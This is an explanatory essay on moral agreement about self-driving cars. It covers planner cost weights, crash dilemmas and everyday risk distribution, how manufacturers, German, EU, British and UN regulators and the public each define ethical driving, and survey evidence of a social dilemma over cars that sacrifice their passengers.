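# Moral agreement on self-driving cars: why manufacturers, regulators and the public differ, and how shared moral judgements can be measured

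## Where a self-driving car makes moral choices

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads. Such cars are already in service. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the American company's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Rules for these cars have to specify how a car should distribute risk among the people on the road, but regulators, manufacturers and the public have different ideas of what ethical driving is. Researchers have therefore tried to find out where people's moral judgements about driving agree, mostly by presenting them with traffic situations in surveys and simulators.

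Most of what follows uses the example of a self-driving car that comes up behind a cyclist on a street with one lane each way, while another car approaches from the front. The self-driving car has just enough room to pass between them. Keeping close to the cyclist puts most of the danger on the cyclist, while moving further out shifts some of it to the people in both cars. The self-driving car can also slow down and wait, which delays its passenger.

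### How the software picks a path

A self-driving car's software chooses a path by comparing numbers, whereas a human driver chooses quickly and mostly by habit. The part of the software that makes this choice, the planner, works out a new path many times a second. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that first generates a set of candidate paths from the car's present position. It then estimates the risk that each path brings to every nearby road user, where risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum risk, as long as a safer one exists, and gives each remaining path a score that combines risk, delay and discomfort. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and the planner repeats the procedure at the next time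 step.

A cost is a number assigned to something undesirable, such as risk or delay, and a weight sets how much that number counts against the others. When a car is behind a cyclist, passing has a high cost for risk and waiting has a high cost for delay. The car squeezes past if delay is weighted heavily enough relative to risk, and otherwise it waits. The car can't work out the right weights by observing traffic, so someone has to set them in advance.

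The transport engineer Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces a table of such costs from a Google patent. The patent describes a car that is stuck behind a truck hiding the traffic light and could change lanes to see better. Hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 100,000, colliding with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and losing the view from one camera 10. Someone had to decide that hitting a pedestrian counts five times as much as colliding with an oncoming vehicle, though Goodall warns that these numbers are examples and may never have been used in a real car.

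Engineers can also let an automatic search set the weights, in which case the moral choice lies in the target they give the search. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested sixteen textbook planners that weigh factors such as comfort, speed and closeness to other road users. For one set of tests, Look tried random weights and kept those that produced the fewest collisions and the paths closest to those of human drivers. A target like this makes human driving the standard, including how much room human drivers leave cyclists.

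Many current systems have no hand-written list of penalties to inspect. Waymo's rivals rely increasingly on "end-to-end" systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). End-to-end planners still typically propose a set of paths, score each one and return the best, as Xu, Zablocki and colleagues note in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo trains its own driving model partly in simulation, where the model receives "rewards or penalties" for what it does, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. A second AI system grades the driving on safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfort, and Waymo adds a separate check on every path before the car follows it. People still decide what earns a penalty, but they do so earlier,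 during training.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes driving software trained in two modes. The "ethical" mode counts the risk to everyone on the road, while the "selfish" mode counts only the risk to the car itself. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model takes a user's request and resets the weights that guide the car's driving, each a whole number from 0 to 10, so a passenger in a hurry could, in principle, change how the car drives.

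### Crash dilemmas and everyday risk

Most public discussion of the subject starts from a story by the philosopher Foot (1967). In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, she imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. Later writers replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and the story and its many variants became known as the trolley problem.

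A crash dilemma replaces the tram with a self-driving car. It is an imagined crash that nobody can avoid, in which the car must harm one party or another. The street with the cyclist becomes a crash dilemma if the oncoming car drifts across the centre line when it is too late for anyone to stop. The self-driving car must then either hit the oncoming car head-on or swerve into the cyclist.

According to Goodall, critics object to the crash dilemma because real emergencies offer more than two options, nobody knows beforehand who will die, sensors give only probabilities, and most drivers never face such a choice. Goodall accepts much of this but still uses the dilemma to look for problems in rules that sound harmless. Suppose engineers program a car to maximise overall safety, and it must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. It will always hit the one with the helmet,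 who is more likely to survive, and many people would call that unfair.

The car's other moral choices are much less dramatic. Its speed, its distance from the car in front and its position in the lane all affect who is in danger and how much. Risk distribution is the way a driving manoeuvre divides the chance and severity of harm among road users. Goodall takes an example from another patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To keep total harm low, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars, who were not consulted, would have slightly more.

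In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used simulations to measure how much risk a car can shift in this way. They ran 683 traffic scenes twice, first with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk and then with one that balanced everyone's. With the second planner, the car took on about 7 to 9 per cent more risk and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent. These figures may not hold on a real street, because the other vehicles did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict its movements. But the car faces the same trade-off beside the cyclist, where moving out protects the rider at some added risk to the people inside.

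The crash dilemma and everyday risk distribution overlap. A European Commission expert group, whose approach Geisslinger and colleagues follow, treats the dilemma as a limiting case of risk management in which harm to somebody is almost certain. Everyday risk deserves more attention because it arises on every trip, though crash dilemmas are easier to put in a survey.

### Judgements, values and theories

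People who disagree about the cyclist may be disagreeing about a moral judgement, moral values or an ethical theory. A moral judgement is a verdict on a particular case, such as "The car should have waited." Moral values are things a person thinks matter in general, such as safety, fairness and obeying the law. An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right.

*Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) sets out the main families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, and in its best-known form, utilitarianism, the best act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Deontology judges an act by whether it conforms to a duty or rule, and virtue ethics by whether a person of good character would do it. All three can support waiting behind the cyclist. A utilitarian may reason that a short delay matters less than the added danger to the rider. A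 deontologist may hold that it is wrong to endanger somebody merely to save time, and a virtue ethicist may say that a considerate driver would hang back.

People can share values and still disagree about a case. Dignum cites research by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found that cultures hold much the same values but rank them differently. Two people might both tick "safety" on a questionnaire, but the one who puts personal enjoyment first will tend to favour protecting the passenger, while the one who puts benevolence first may favour the pedestrians.

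Foot's discussion of the tram shows how people can agree on a verdict while holding different theories. Utilitarians think the driver should steer towards the one man because five deaths are worse than one. Foot agreed that the driver should do this, but reasoned that the driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, cannot keep both, and so should do the least injury possible. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless the judge has an innocent man executed. Someone who only counts lives seems bound to approve the execution, since it also sacrifices one person to save five. Foot held that the judge must refuse, because the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to bring them aid.

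Two people who agree about the tram case may disagree about the judge case. The same problem arises when measuring agreement one case at a time, because people who agree about the cyclist may not agree about the motorcyclist with the helmet.

### Agreement on verdicts, principles and procedure

Agreement on verdicts means that people agree what to do in a case, whatever their reasons. The legal scholar Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that courts and democracies depend heavily on such agreement. Sunstein observed in *The Autonomy of Law in Law and Economics* (1997) that utilitarians and deontologists who follow Kant can both think a speed limit makes sense. Asking people for their reasons can undo an agreement they already have. Sunstein tells of a law school that hired new teachers without much trouble, candidate by candidate, until one decision forced the staff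 to debate the theory behind their choices, after which the process stopped working well.

*The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) recounts a case from Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the staff of an American commission on research with human subjects. The eleven commissioners usually agreed on their recommendations, even quite detailed ones. When asked why, they gave different reasons, which for the Catholics were Catholic and for the humanists humanist.

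Agreement on principles means agreement on the reasons, or at least on a general standard. In Britain, for example, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving cars. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that these must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Few people would object to that. The government's notice, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, divides the standard into five themes, including anticipating hazards and interacting with other road users. A cyclist and a delivery driver could accept every theme and still disagree about whether a careful driver would have overtaken on a particular street.

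Agreement on procedure concerns who decides and how. A deadlocked committee may agree to take a vote, and Benjamin argues that the result then belongs to the whole group, including the members who lost. This holds only if everyone accepted the vote beforehand. For self-driving cars, the British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited comments on the draft principles from the public, local authorities and businesses. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final text should go before Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). A cyclist who dislikes the outcome may still accept that it was reached fairly. Holding a consultation does not show that people accept this, so they would have to be asked.

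### Who the stakeholders are

Stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the rules, differ widely in what they can decide. Manufacturers and their engineers have the most direct control over the weights, since they choose the costs, the training and the tests. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that the job of balancing safety, travel time and ethics now falls mainly on the designer. Not every designer wants that job. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their ethical principles equal weight in their simulations, but only as an example, and wrote that the real values should come from a "social consensus" among all road users.

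Regulators decide whether a car may drive on public roads. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of checking that a vehicle meets them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In Britain the Secretary of State for Transport will use the safety principles to decide which cars to authorise. A regulator can refuse to authorise a car that passes cyclists too closely without setting any weights in the car's planner.

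Passengers can choose not to ride in a self-driving car, and buyers can choose another make, but other road users have no such choice. A cyclist never agreed to share the street with the car and can influence it only indirectly, by voting, complaining or responding to a consultation. Professional drivers, such as those of taxis, buses and lorries, work in the same traffic all day and know its unwritten customs, and some may lose work to the new cars. In the British consultation, they could comment on the same terms as anyone else.

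In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, a worldwide online survey about crash dilemmas, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that people need to agree beforehand on how a car should handle such dilemmas, however rare they are. They concede that nobody knows how often the dilemmas occur, since drivers who die in a crash cannot report having faced one and survivors may not have noticed. Their argument has some force because engineers program the car's response long before the emergency, when there is still time to discuss it. The argument is even stronger for everyday risks, which are clearly not rare.

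Awad and colleagues' other reason is practical. They held that neither engineers nor ethicists could settle policy alone, though they did not think public opinion should necessarily settle it either. People must be willing to buy the cars, and others to tolerate them on the road. Even if all ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be useless if citizens rejected it and kept driving ordinary cars.

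## What manufacturers, regulators and the public each count as ethical driving

Manufacturers mostly describe ethical driving as obeying traffic law and avoiding collisions, especially those for which they would be liable. Regulators want a self-driving car to drive at least as well as a careful human, and in Germany and the European Union they also restrict how it may choose between people in a crash. The public also wants safe, law-abiding cars, but tends to judge a car more by how it behaves on the street than by its crash rate.

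### Manufacturers: obeying the law and avoiding blame

The most detailed study of the industry's view, *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021), is now several years old. The researchers examined business and technical reports from companies with a permit to test self-driving cars in California. In June 2020, 66 companies held such a permit, and they found 86 usable documents from 29 of them. They took a list of 21 ethical issues from published AI guidelines, then read the documents and picked out statements on each issue. Next, they chose search words for each issue, used a program to count them, and corrected the results by checking the context.

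More companies wrote about safety and cybersecurity than about any other issue. Sustainability and the common good came next, followed by human oversight. None of the 29 companies addressed fairness or discrimination. Martinho and colleagues suggest that companies favour safety because they need customers' trust and because engineers can offer technical solutions to safety problems. Fairness is harder to address through engineering. For example, better sensors can't settle how much danger a cyclist should bear to save a passenger ten seconds.

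More than half of the 238 academic articles that Martinho and colleagues reviewed mentioned the trolley problem, but the company documents contained no crash dilemmas of that kind. Companies did accept that crashes would happen. Toyota wrote that no automated system was "likely to prevent crashes entirely", and other companies wrote about "edge cases", meaning rare and difficult situations that they tested in simulation. Nuro came closest to a crash dilemma, though an easy one because its delivery vehicles carry no passengers. It stated that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people outside above its contents.

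Martinho and colleagues concluded that companies were trying to minimize their liability. Honda asked for laws that would make clear who is responsible after an accident. BMW wanted a "black box" in each car to help divide responsibility between human and machine. Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a mathematical model of blame called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines what counts as a dangerous situation and the proper response to it. Under the model, whoever fails to respond properly is to blame. According to Mobileye, a car that follows the model will never cause an accident. Intel wrote that the car would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast".

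The simplest part of the model, which the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017, sets the smallest safe gap between a car and the vehicle in front:

gap = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2c

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the vehicle in front, and t is the time the car behind takes to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes only at rate b, while the vehicle in front brakes at its maximum rate, c. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

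Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then about 26 metres. If engineers assume that the vehicle in front can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to about 21 metres. The guarantee against blame therefore depends on assumptions about other people's driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism that these assumptions may be too simple for mixed traffic. The model also has no rule for dividing risk between two people when neither has done anything wrong.

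Reducing a manufacturer's liability can conflict with reducing harm. Martinho and colleagues describe an argument by the legal writer Wu about how a manufacturer might program a car for a crash. If the car swerves to kill fewer people, a court may treat this as deliberately targeting the victims and award heavy damages. If the car stays on course, more people die but the manufacturer probably pays less. Programming the car simply to try to avoid any collision carries the lowest liability, even though more people will die than in either other case if the attempt fails. Martinho and colleagues warn that the argument simplifies the law, but it shows why a company might prefer to talk about collision avoidance.

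Companies wrote these documents for investors, customers and regulators, so the documents mainly show how the companies wanted to appear. Their engineering may have been different. The two Google patents that Goodall discussed both involve weighing risks to other people. One assigns a value to the harm of hitting a pedestrian, and the other describes a car that moves away from a truck and towards a small car. Google's engineers had therefore worked out ways to shift risk between road users by the time the industry's reports were leaving out fairness, although the patents don't prove that any car drives that way.

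More recently, companies have argued from their crash records. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, by the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026), gives Waymo's figures for more than 220 million miles of driving. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 93 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians and 84 per cent fewer crashes with cyclists. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers.

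These figures are partly relevant to fairness, since pedestrians and cyclists both benefited. But they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers and can't show how a car divides the remaining risk when it must favour one person over another. For example, two cars with the same crash record could leave cyclists different amounts of room.

When the British government asked for evidence on its safety standard in 2025, industry respondents opposed a standard stricter than that of a careful and competent human driver. They argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that one would be unrealistic, impossible to measure and inconsistent with the coming international rules. When the government published its draft, ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported it on behalf of the British transport-technology industry. The international association of car makers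 welcomed the similar United Nations texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

### Germany and the European Union: limits on choosing between people

Germany was the first country to publish official ethical rules for self-driving cars. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry issued twenty of them in 2017. Rule 7 gives human life priority over everything else in an unavoidable accident, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Nuro's policy on groceries is consistent with this rule.

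Rule 9, on choosing between people, forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, and forbids setting one victim off against another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. The commission accepted that engineers may aim for fewer injuries overall, but refused to let a car sacrifice one identified person to save several others. The two are hard to distinguish exactly, because a car that aims for fewer injuries will sometimes hit one person in order to miss two.

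In the Moral Machine survey, respondents strongly preferred to spare children, and Martinho and colleagues note that this preference conflicts with rule 9. The researchers who ran the survey replied that a government would find it hard to explain why children get no special protection.

The commission's rules were advisory, but German legislators wrote part of them into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under the Act, a self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, so it leaves open whether a car may consider how many people are in its path.

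Another clause of the Act matters more for everyday driving. If a car could continue its journey only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be far away. The supervisor can then approve the manoeuvre, so a person makes the final decision on when to break a rule. In the documents that Martinho and colleagues read, companies had disagreed about who should make that decision. Mercedes-Benz and Intel wanted the car to keep the authority to decide, while the Chinese-founded company AutoX let remote operators overrule it.

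The European Commission's expert group published twenty non-binding recommendations in 2020. It wanted cars to make up for the greater vulnerability of some road users by adapting to cyclists and pedestrians, instead of requiring them to adapt to cars. The group also suggested three ways to handle cases where there is good reason for a car to break a traffic rule. Legislators could change the rule or allow an exception, or the car could hand the decision to a human.

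*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) later set binding European rules for the type approval of three kinds of fully automated vehicle. Type approval is the official certificate that a vehicle model meets the legal requirements. The rules cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area, such as robotaxis, vehicles that run along a fixed route, and vehicles that park themselves. The vehicles must obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in, keep appropriate distances from other road users and give the highest priority to human life.

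For emergencies, the regulation repeats the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. It also provides that protecting people outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to protecting those inside, so a manufacturer may not sell a car that always saves its passengers at other people's expense. It does not require equal treatment, and a car that gave people outside extra protection would apparently comply.

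Under the regulation, a car's emergency strategy should also take the vulnerability of road users into account, which may conflict with the ban on considering personal characteristics. A cyclist is more vulnerable than someone in a car, and a self-driving car may presumably allow for that. An elderly pedestrian is more vulnerable than a young one, but age is clearly a personal characteristic. Goodall's motorcyclist with the helmet is a less clear case, because a helmet is equipment and the provisions don't specify whether wearing one counts as a personal characteristic.

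Outside emergencies, manufacturers have considerable freedom. They must show that a car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than human-driven vehicles pose in comparable services and situations. They also set their own criteria for what counts as safe enough, taking account of accident data, the state of technology and the performance of careful human drivers. Because the requirement concerns overall risk, a car could meet it while shifting some danger from its passengers to cyclists, provided the total did not rise.

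The regulation was still in force in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March to add detailed requirements for cars that park themselves, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. Each member state still makes its own traffic law, so the same car may have to behave differently around cyclists in different countries.

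### Britain: the careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for the safety principles governing self-driving cars. The cars should meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and British roads should be safer with them than without them.

The government's legal advisers, the Law Commissions, had considered three standards for the cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The second is close to Mobileye's idea of a car that never causes an accident. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. The Commissions left the choice to the government.

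The Act's standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than that of an average driver. *Automated vehicles* points out that average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The paper also mentions one operator that compares its software with an "ideal human driver" who never gets tired or distracted, and suggests that this standard may be much the same as the Act's.

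Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government refused for practical reasons. Few self-driving cars have driven in Britain, so there would be too little data for a statistically sound answer. Human crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have recorded collisions unreliably. A self-driving car's crash rate can only be measured once the cars are on the road, but the Secretary of State has to decide before then.

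The draft instead lists ten principles that describe how a car should behave. Three of them bear directly on risk distribution:

- Under principle 1, the car should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads.
- Under principle 6, the car should try to minimise risk to its occupants and to others, and should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
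- Under principle 7, the car should interact safely with all road users and be considerate around those most at risk, including cyclists.

Principle 6 is stricter than the European definition of unreasonable risk, because under it a fall in total harm can't excuse a large increase for one group. It would apply to Goodall's car in the middle lane, which lowers total harm by moving a little closer to small cars. But the draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so it is unclear whether that car would break the principle. It also doesn't rank the principles, so a car has no rule for choosing when obeying the law and being considerate to a cyclist require different manoeuvres.

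The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for cars that keep themselves in lane. Such a driver would be someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An examiner could at least judge whether that driver would have overtaken the cyclist, though two examiners might disagree.

The Act is law, but the principles were still a draft in December 2026.

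### The United Nations, the United States and China

The two UN texts approved in June 2026 use almost the same standard. A self-driving car must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's report on the draft, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. One text, Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and the British government expected it to come into force in early 2027. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries that vote for a global technical regulation must begin their own process for adopting it but may still decide against it.

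Both texts rely more on evidence and monitoring from the manufacturer than on a fixed test that a car passes or fails. A manufacturer has to present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It must also have an audited system for managing safety, monitor its cars on the road and report on their performance, according to UN News (2026). This approach leaves room for different designs, but the manufacturer makes the first argument about what is safe enough. An authority without its own view of how to distribute risk fairly may have little to check that argument against.

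In May 2026 the negotiators also argued about whether animals count as road users. The advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding them to the definition of "other road users". The draft already described animals' behaviour on the road in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question until July, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany's rule 7, by contrast, requires a car to put people before animals.

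In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations but called them the beginning of a framework that will need refining. That seems right for ethics in particular, since careful drivers disagree about when to pass a cyclist.

The United States has given less official attention to ethics than Germany. The federal road-safety agency included "ethical considerations" in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles but left them out of the voluntary guidance that replaced it in 2017, treating them as a matter for further discussion and research. At a UN meeting in January 2026, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the American representative praised the draft global regulation and said that her government intended to publish it for public comment. China's representative said that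 her country was basing a national regulation on the draft but adding extra and more detailed provisions, so a common UN text may still lead to different national rules.

### How safe the public wants the cars to be

When the previous British government proposed a "competent and careful" standard for self-driving cars, 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation were in favour and 39 per cent against. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one. People choose whether to answer a consultation, and organisations answer too, so these percentages don't measure national opinion.

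The Department for Transport later commissioned six public workshops in three parts of the country to discuss the standard at length. *Automated vehicles* reports moderate support for "careful and competent", although participants often found the phrase vague. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. Somebody suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and the others liked the idea. Participants usually described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and interacting safely with other road users, and seldom mentioned statistics.

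A survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which the same paper summarises, found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making the cars safer than careful and competent human drivers could raise public support considerably. Telling people about the cars' safety features also worked better than telling them about human error.

Slotkin's explanation for such high demands is that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare a self-driving car with an idealised picture of themselves. A car that is merely safer than the average driver then seems less safe than their own driving. The workshops fit this explanation fairly well, since people liked the official standard more when they heard that it was above average. But people may also want a higher standard for a machine because a company profits from it, or because a single software fault could affect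 thousands of cars at once, so the workshops don't prove the explanation.

The public may care about more than the number of collisions. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argues that vehicle engineers concentrate on preventing collisions, while the people he surveyed also cared how severe a collision would be. In another of his studies, participants strongly preferred cars that could detect a collision and behave properly afterwards, and they were willing to pay for the technology. A car's behaviour after a collision can add to the harm, as it did in San Francisco in 2023, when a car run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. Krügel noted that regulations did not require cars to detect collisions reliably. The EU regulation does require a car to stop after an accident, but the car can do so only if it detects the accident.

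People's approval also depends on whether they imagine themselves as passengers. Many approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but would rather ride in cars that protect passengers.

### Reactions to real incidents

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated each dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, and some asked remote staff for confirmation before going on. According to Slotkin, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still with their hazard lights flashing, sometimes several at one junction, while human drivers honked and steered round them. A member of the city's governing board called for a hearing, and some safety experts saw the episode as a warning.

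Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during the power cut without a crash or an injury. Slotkin takes the public reaction as evidence of a double standard, since about 115 people die in crashes with human drivers on an average day in the United States and few of those deaths make the news. The comparison is fair for injuries, but the people who complained were stuck behind stationary cars in a blackout, which an injury count doesn't measure. A careful human driver would probably have crossed the junction without contacting anyone for help.

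On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London. The car was leaving a queue of traffic to turn right into a side street, and the motorbike was coming the other way. According to O'Malley (2026) in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, many people took a photograph posted on Bluesky as conclusive proof that self-driving cars are dangerous and should not be on British streets. A photograph taken afterwards can't show who was at fault or whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. But the reaction suggests that a manufacturer that relies on being legally blameless may still lose the public's trust.

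These reactions are useful for showing what people notice, including blocked junctions and sudden turns as well as injuries. They are poor evidence of what most people think, because they come from people who were annoyed or alarmed enough to speak up.

### One case: crossing a solid line for a cyclist

The three conceptions often lead to the same manoeuvre, but they differ most clearly when obeying a rule stops a car from giving somebody room. If the street with the cyclist has a solid white line down the middle and nothing is coming the other way, the car can wait behind the cyclist, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of space.

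Britain's Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. It also advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space when overtaking at up to 30 mph. If the cyclist is doing 12 mph, crossing the line breaks the law, and passing within the lane with less than 1.5 metres of space ignores the advice. Staying behind the cyclist breaks no rule, but it may delay the passenger and everyone behind for some time.

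Krügel mentions a real case of a similar choice, in which a Waymo car drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to get past people on unicycles and scooters. He lists it among the unusual behaviour that had attracted attention, so the car was criticised even though it gave people room.

The table shows how each conception applies to the cyclist at 12 mph. The manoeuvres are inferred from the documents and workshops above, because none of them covered this exact case.

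| Whose conception | Likely manoeuvre | Reason | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Wait | The car breaks no law and avoids a collision for which the company could be liable | How much delay passengers and other drivers should accept |
| Regulators | Wait; in Germany, a human supervisor may approve another manoeuvre if the car cannot otherwise continue | Traffic law applies, and the car must also protect vulnerable road users | Whether consideration for a cyclist can ever justify crossing the line |
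| The public | Wait, or cross the line with plenty of room | People expect a good driver to obey the law and to take care around cyclists | Which of the two matters more when they conflict |

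## How these differences hold up common rules

These differences make a common rule harder to reach for four reasons. People approve of rules they would not choose for their own car. Manufacturers have good reason not to state any priorities, legislators and engineers use the word "safe" in different senses, and a car sold in several countries has to satisfy several sets of rules. Legislators have still passed laws, mostly by leaving the hardest choices open.

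### A rule that people approve of but would not buy

A social dilemma is a conflict in which people want others to follow a rule that they would not choose for themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found one in people's attitudes to crash dilemmas. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with just under 2,000 participants in total. All were US residents who worked on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each received 25 cents.

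The first three surveys mainly asked what would be moral. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with another person. Participants rated the sacrifice slightly above the midpoint of the morality scale even when that person was a family member.

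People answered differently when asked what they would buy. Participants in the third survey rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each one was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and once for how likely they were to buy a car with it. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for buying.

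The last two surveys asked about the law. In the fifth, 376 people rated whether the law should enforce such sacrifices. Even the highest average agreement, when a car's software could save ten pedestrians, was only roughly 40 on a 100-point scale. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a car, and the median was 59 for a car without such regulation and 21 for one with it. These ratings aren't vote shares, so they can't predict a referendum, but they suggest that the 76 per cent in the first survey could be a very poor guide to support for such a law.

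The table uses invented numbers to show how buyers can end up with a result that none of them wants. Each number is one person's yearly risk of death, in chances per million, and adds their risk as a passenger to their risk as a pedestrian. The passenger risk is 1 in a car that puts its passenger first and 3 in a car that minimises deaths. The pedestrian risk is 10 if other people's cars put their passengers first and 4 if those cars minimise deaths.

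| This person's car | Other people's cars minimise deaths | Other people's cars put passengers first |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its passenger first | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Minimises deaths | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

Whatever other people buy, this person is safer in a car that puts its passenger first. Everyone else has the same reason to buy one, which creates what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone ends up with a risk of 11, but the risk would have been 7 if they had all bought cars that minimise deaths.

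The table explains market failure better than it explains opposition to a law. A law would lower everyone's risk from 11 to 7, so even a selfish voter should support it, yet most participants did not. Perhaps they disliked the idea of a government deciding who dies. They may also have compared the regulated car with continuing to drive themselves, an option the table leaves out.

Bonnefon and colleagues worried that a mandate could lead to more deaths because people can choose not to buy self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some country, self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them, and a rule about crash dilemmas would prevent 10 more. If the rule put buyers off and delayed the cars by one year, it would take 90 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had allowed.

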